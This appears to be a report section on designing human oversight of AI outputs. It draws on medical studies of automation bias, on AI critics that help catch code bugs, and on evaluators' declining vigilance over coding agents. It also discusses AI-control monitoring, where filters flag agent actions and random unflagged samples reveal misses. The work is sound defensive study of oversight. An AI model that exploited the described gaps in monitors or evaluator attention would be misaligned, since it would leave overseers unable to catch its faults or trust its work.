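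Developers can more safely use confidence to decide which judgements to recheck. If an evaluator is unsure for no good reason, the developer wastes a second look but doesn't corrupt the training data. The developer should also recheck a random sample of confident judgements, because evaluators would be confident when they miss a persuasive fault. If the confident judgements are wrong as often as the hesitant ones, the developer might as well choose all the rechecks at random.

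## Help from AI tools, and relying on them too much

A developer who can't find better evaluators can give the existing ones an AI assistant that points out possible faults. Radiologists have used similar software, called *computer-aided detection*, for more than twenty years, and research on radiologists describes two opposite errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to overlook what it fails to flag. *Algorithmic aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. The second term appears in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies.

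### Three ways to combine a person and an assistant

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an AI-written program is safe to use, and an assistant can mark suspicious lines.

With *advice first*, the reviewer opens the program with the assistant's marks already in place, reads it and decides. Automation bias can lead the reviewer to accept a mark on a harmless line, or to skim the unmarked lines because the assistant found nothing there.

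With *comments afterwards*, the reviewer reads the unmarked program and records a verdict, then sees the assistant's marks and may change the verdict. The assistant can't distort the first reading, but the reviewer may still abandon a correct verdict, or defend a wrong one because they have already committed to it.

With a *separate reader*, the reviewer and the assistant each judge the program without seeing the other's answer. As in double reading, a rule or another person settles disagreements. Both errors can now affect that person, who has to decide how much weight to give the assistant's objection.

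### Advice before the decision

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested prompts in a search for rare tumours. In four experiments, 152 people without medical training each judged 300 breast X-rays, 30 of which contained a tumour. A message beside the image warned of cancer for 20 of the 30 tumours and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only about 18% of the warnings were right. The warning read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. In one experiment with each wording, the remaining images had no message, and in the other they had an all-clear such as "Cancer Absent".

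Overall, people missed more tumours when there was no warning and raised more false alarms when there was one. The gap in misses was larger when every image had a message. People missed the fewest tumours when a definite warning appeared on suspicious images only, which suggests that an AI assistant should mark doubtful lines of code without labelling the rest as sound. But every group saw some messages, so it's unclear whether people would have done better without them. In the experiment with occasional "Cancer Likely" warnings, people also missed more of the tumours that came with a warning, which Patterson and Kunar can't explain.

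Professionals are also affected. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of both changes. All ten read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading.

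The largest effects come from an experiment with a fake AI system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them the system's suggested rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

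| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the mammograms unaided, so each gap combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did include unaided readings. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experience helps, but with only three readers at each level, the study doesn't show that experts are immune to wrong advice.

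### When flawed advice still helps

Whether advice reduces misses depends on how many faults the assistant flags. Let f be that share, a the share of flagged faults that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of unflagged faults that the evaluator finds anyway. Then

share of faults caught = a × f + b × (1 − f)

Suppose an evaluator would catch 70% of faults unaided. With the assistant, they accept 95% of the faults it flags but find only 40% of those it doesn't. This drop from 70% to 40% is similar to the one Taib and colleagues measured. The assistant then reduces misses overall if it flags more than about 55% of the faults, and increases them if it flags fewer.

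Good screening software seems to be well past this point. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

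| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row is the trial's main result. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the researchers' preset standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

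These results don't contradict the experiments on wrong advice. Researchers put many software mistakes into those experiments, while the radiologists in MASAI saw mistakes only as often as the software made them. Automation bias may still have led radiologists in the AI group to miss some cancers, but the software's correct marks more than made up for those misses. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the way scans were assigned to readers.

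### Comments after an independent judgement

Radiologists using the older detection software normally read the mammogram first, then switched on the software's marks and looked again. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people found more cancers this way than when they saw the marks from the start. They also cite a large study by Lehman and colleagues in which the older software did not improve screening in American practice, so reading the mammogram first isn't enough if the software is poor.

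Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared consulting a language model before and after answering. In sessions randomly assigned to one order or the other, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start. Others first answered without it, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted in their answers for comment.

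| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before any AI | 75% |
| The same doctors after the AI's comments | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so a doctor who copied its answers would have done well. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order protects people from bad advice.

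The doctors also seem to have influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, its "independent" analysis leaned towards them. An evaluator who asks an assistant to comment should therefore get its verdict before sharing their own.

Doctors don't always perform better when they use a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, with 92 doctors, in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions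 by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them from its mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Doctors whose AI suggestions contained serious planted errors in half the cases still reasoned less accurately than doctors who received unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

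### Good advice that people ignored

The best evidence on ignored advice comes from an experiment in 16 Kenyan clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers, who treat patients without being doctors, a language model that commented on their notes during the consultation. Another 51 worked without it. Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but this difference could be due to chance.

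Experts then reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. They considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Some officers may have known things about the patient or the clinic's supplies that weren't in the notes, but the figures still suggest that much useful advice went unused.

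The officers' notes contained more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans than the other group's, but there was no clear change in patients' health. Similarly, an AI assistant might help evaluators write fuller justifications without making their verdicts much more accurate.

### AI as a separate reader

In British breast screening, AI can replace the second human reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using Google software on the past mammograms of 45,602 women. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed arbitration. With more than three years of follow-up, the researchers could include 371 cancers found only after the original screening, either through symptoms or at the next round. The table shows how many of these each arrangement would have caught early,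 calculated from the published percentages.

| Of 371 later cancers | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reader flagged the case | 51 | 124 |
| The arbiters also recalled the woman | 21 | 31 |

The AI found many cancers that a second person would have missed, but the arbiters rejected most of these findings. The final detection rate across all cancers was almost the same with the AI (49.2%) as without it (48.0%).

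The arbiters had some reason to be sceptical. In the arrangement with the AI, they removed about 33 false alarms for every cancer they missed. They overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and experts had established where the cancer was for 84 of these. In 24 of those 84, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 36, it had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who checked the marked spot would have found nothing. An AI assistant for code could avoid some of this problem by supplying a test that fails because of the fault, instead of only marking a line.

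Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Other studies found more benefit. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, from a Scottish screening service, reports that AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 cancers on top of the 106 that routine screening found among 10,889 women. The number of extra cancers diagnosed probably depends on how carefully people follow up cases where the AI disagrees with them.

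In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists saw a first reader's marks, which came from either another radiologist or an AI system. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. Radiologists also corrected more errors when they knew who had made the marks (19.1% against 13.6%). Telling evaluators that advice comes from a machine may therefore make them check it more carefully.

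But wrong marks were easier to correct than missing ones. Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. The second reader knows where to look when checking a false mark, but has to find a missed cancer without a mark as a guide.

### Panels of doctors and models

Humans and AI models can be more accurate together than either is alone if they make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, single models, and groups of only doctors or only models. When the models failed to name the right disease, doctors often had it on their lists.

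The doctors and the models answered separately, and the researchers combined the answers by a rule, so no doctor could defer to a model's confident answer or dismiss it. The study used written cases, though, and the gain might shrink if a doctor could overrule the group, as in Warren and colleagues' study.

Screening simulations suggest something similar. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found in Australian data that AI readers compared well with individual radiologists but couldn't match the existing system of several readers. Using the AI as one of the readers, or letting it decide only the cases where its confidence was very high, raised detection by 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

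People who talk with a model can also outperform it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used ChatGPT listed the right disease first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other students. They also did better than ChatGPT alone, so they must have added something, if only by recognising some of its wrong answers. The trial had just three cases, which makes it weak evidence of how often this happens.

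### Assistance for people who evaluate AI

The best-known early test of AI assistance for evaluators is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code, using model-written programs into which people had inserted bugs and described them. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

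The model also invented bugs, which could mislead an evaluator into rejecting correct code. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, as in Sossavi and colleagues' study. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the error rates are out of date.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Using the AI's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere was more accurate than using either alone. AI assistance could then improve the people's ratings further. However, people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

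This fits the experiments described earlier, in which longer and firmer explanations increased people's trust without making them better at spotting wrong answers. Evaluators who are shown evidence can check it, instead of mostly just agreeing with a verdict. But the assistant still chooses which evidence to show, so a biased selection could mislead them too.

### How checking declines

People who oversee AI agents often check carefully at first and then stop. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others approved commands without reading them, or watched YouTube while the agent worked and then checked only whether the result ran.

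Some people deliberately checked less when little was at stake or they were in a hurry, which can be a sensible use of time. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One said that discovering the AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of these 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far they got.

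| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the fault in other ways. Most failures happened despite some checking. Five participants saw evidence of a fault but didn't recognise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would.

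Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the fault in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Advanced programmers found more faults than beginners, but frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

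A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Results improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Practice or suspicion of a trap could explain the improvement, but it still gives developers a reason to show evaluators the faults they missed.

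### An assistant that shares the model's blind spots

Some participants asked the coding agent to check its own work or write the tests. If an agent's code is based on a mistake about how refunds work, its tests may well leave refunds out too, so the code will pass and the evaluator will have two reassuring signs that come from the same mistake.

A separate assistant can have this problem if it comes from the same company as the model being evaluated or learned from similar data. Radiologists don't face an equivalent risk, because a tumour and the detection software have no common origin. Choosing an assistant from another company should help, but perhaps not much, since Afrin and Shihab's work on AI judges suggests that even models from different families share many errors.

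The evaluator in the earlier example catches 70% of faults unaided. Suppose an assistant flags 80% of the bugs planted to test it, but only 40% of the faults in a related model's work. The table compares showing the evaluator the assistant's advice first with using the assistant as a separate reader, assuming that the evaluator's own finds are unrelated to the assistant's. The last column shows the result if people accept only three in ten of the assistant's extra finds, somewhat like Warren and colleagues' arbiters.

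| Faults the assistant flags | Advice first | Separate reader, all extra finds accepted | Separate reader, 30% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% caught | 94% | 77% |
| 40% | 62% caught | 82% | 74% |
| None | 40% caught | 70% | 70% |

An AI assistant that looked useful in testing makes the evaluator worse at catching errors when the evaluator sees its advice before judging. If the assistant instead checks the work separately, it may add little, but it can't reduce the number of errors caught as long as knowing about it doesn't make the evaluator less careful.

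Evaluators who share one AI assistant can also start making the same errors instead of independent ones, because people who rely on the same marks tend to overlook the same lines. Training on their judgements could then favour faults that the assistant leaves unmarked.

A developer should therefore test an assistant on both planted faults and real ones from the model under review, such as bugs that users reported later, and repeat the test after each round of training. Medical software can need rechecking too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to adjust the system's threshold.

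### Matching the arrangement to the task

Showing evaluators the assistant's advice first suits tasks where they can check each flag in seconds and the assistant finds most of the faults. Good candidates are checks for broken links, non-existent citations and code that fails a test. MASAI is the strongest evidence for showing advice first, and Sánchez points out that medical AI has helped most in such tasks, where people can look at the marked spot. Evaluators may also need some guidance before they read long agent logs.

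For audits that depend on judgement, such as whether a safety argument holds, the evidence favours separate verdicts from the evaluator and the assistant. Checking a fluent argument takes much the same reasoning as reaching the conclusion independently, so an evaluator who sees the assistant's opinion first has little to test it against. Separate judgements helped in the mixed panels, but people can easily lose that benefit, as Warren and colleagues' arbiters did. Someone should therefore have to investigate each objection from the assistant and record a reason for rejecting it. When there is no third person to do this, the assistant can instead comment after the evaluator has given a verdict, as long as the developer keeps that first verdict. No experiment has yet compared all three arrangements on the same AI outputs, so these recommendations rest mainly on evidence from medicine.

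Some safety plans can't use separate verdicts for everything. AISI describes *AI control* methods, which aim to keep possibly untrustworthy AI systems from doing harm. In these methods, automated filters monitor an agent's actions and people confirm any disruptive response, so people mostly see what the filters flag. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged actions, without saying which are which, would show what the filters miss.

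Developers should also have evaluators do some work without the assistant. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months might explain the drop. If evaluators lose skill in the same way, their unassisted verdicts will become a weaker check on the assistant, and a developer who measures only assisted work won't notice.
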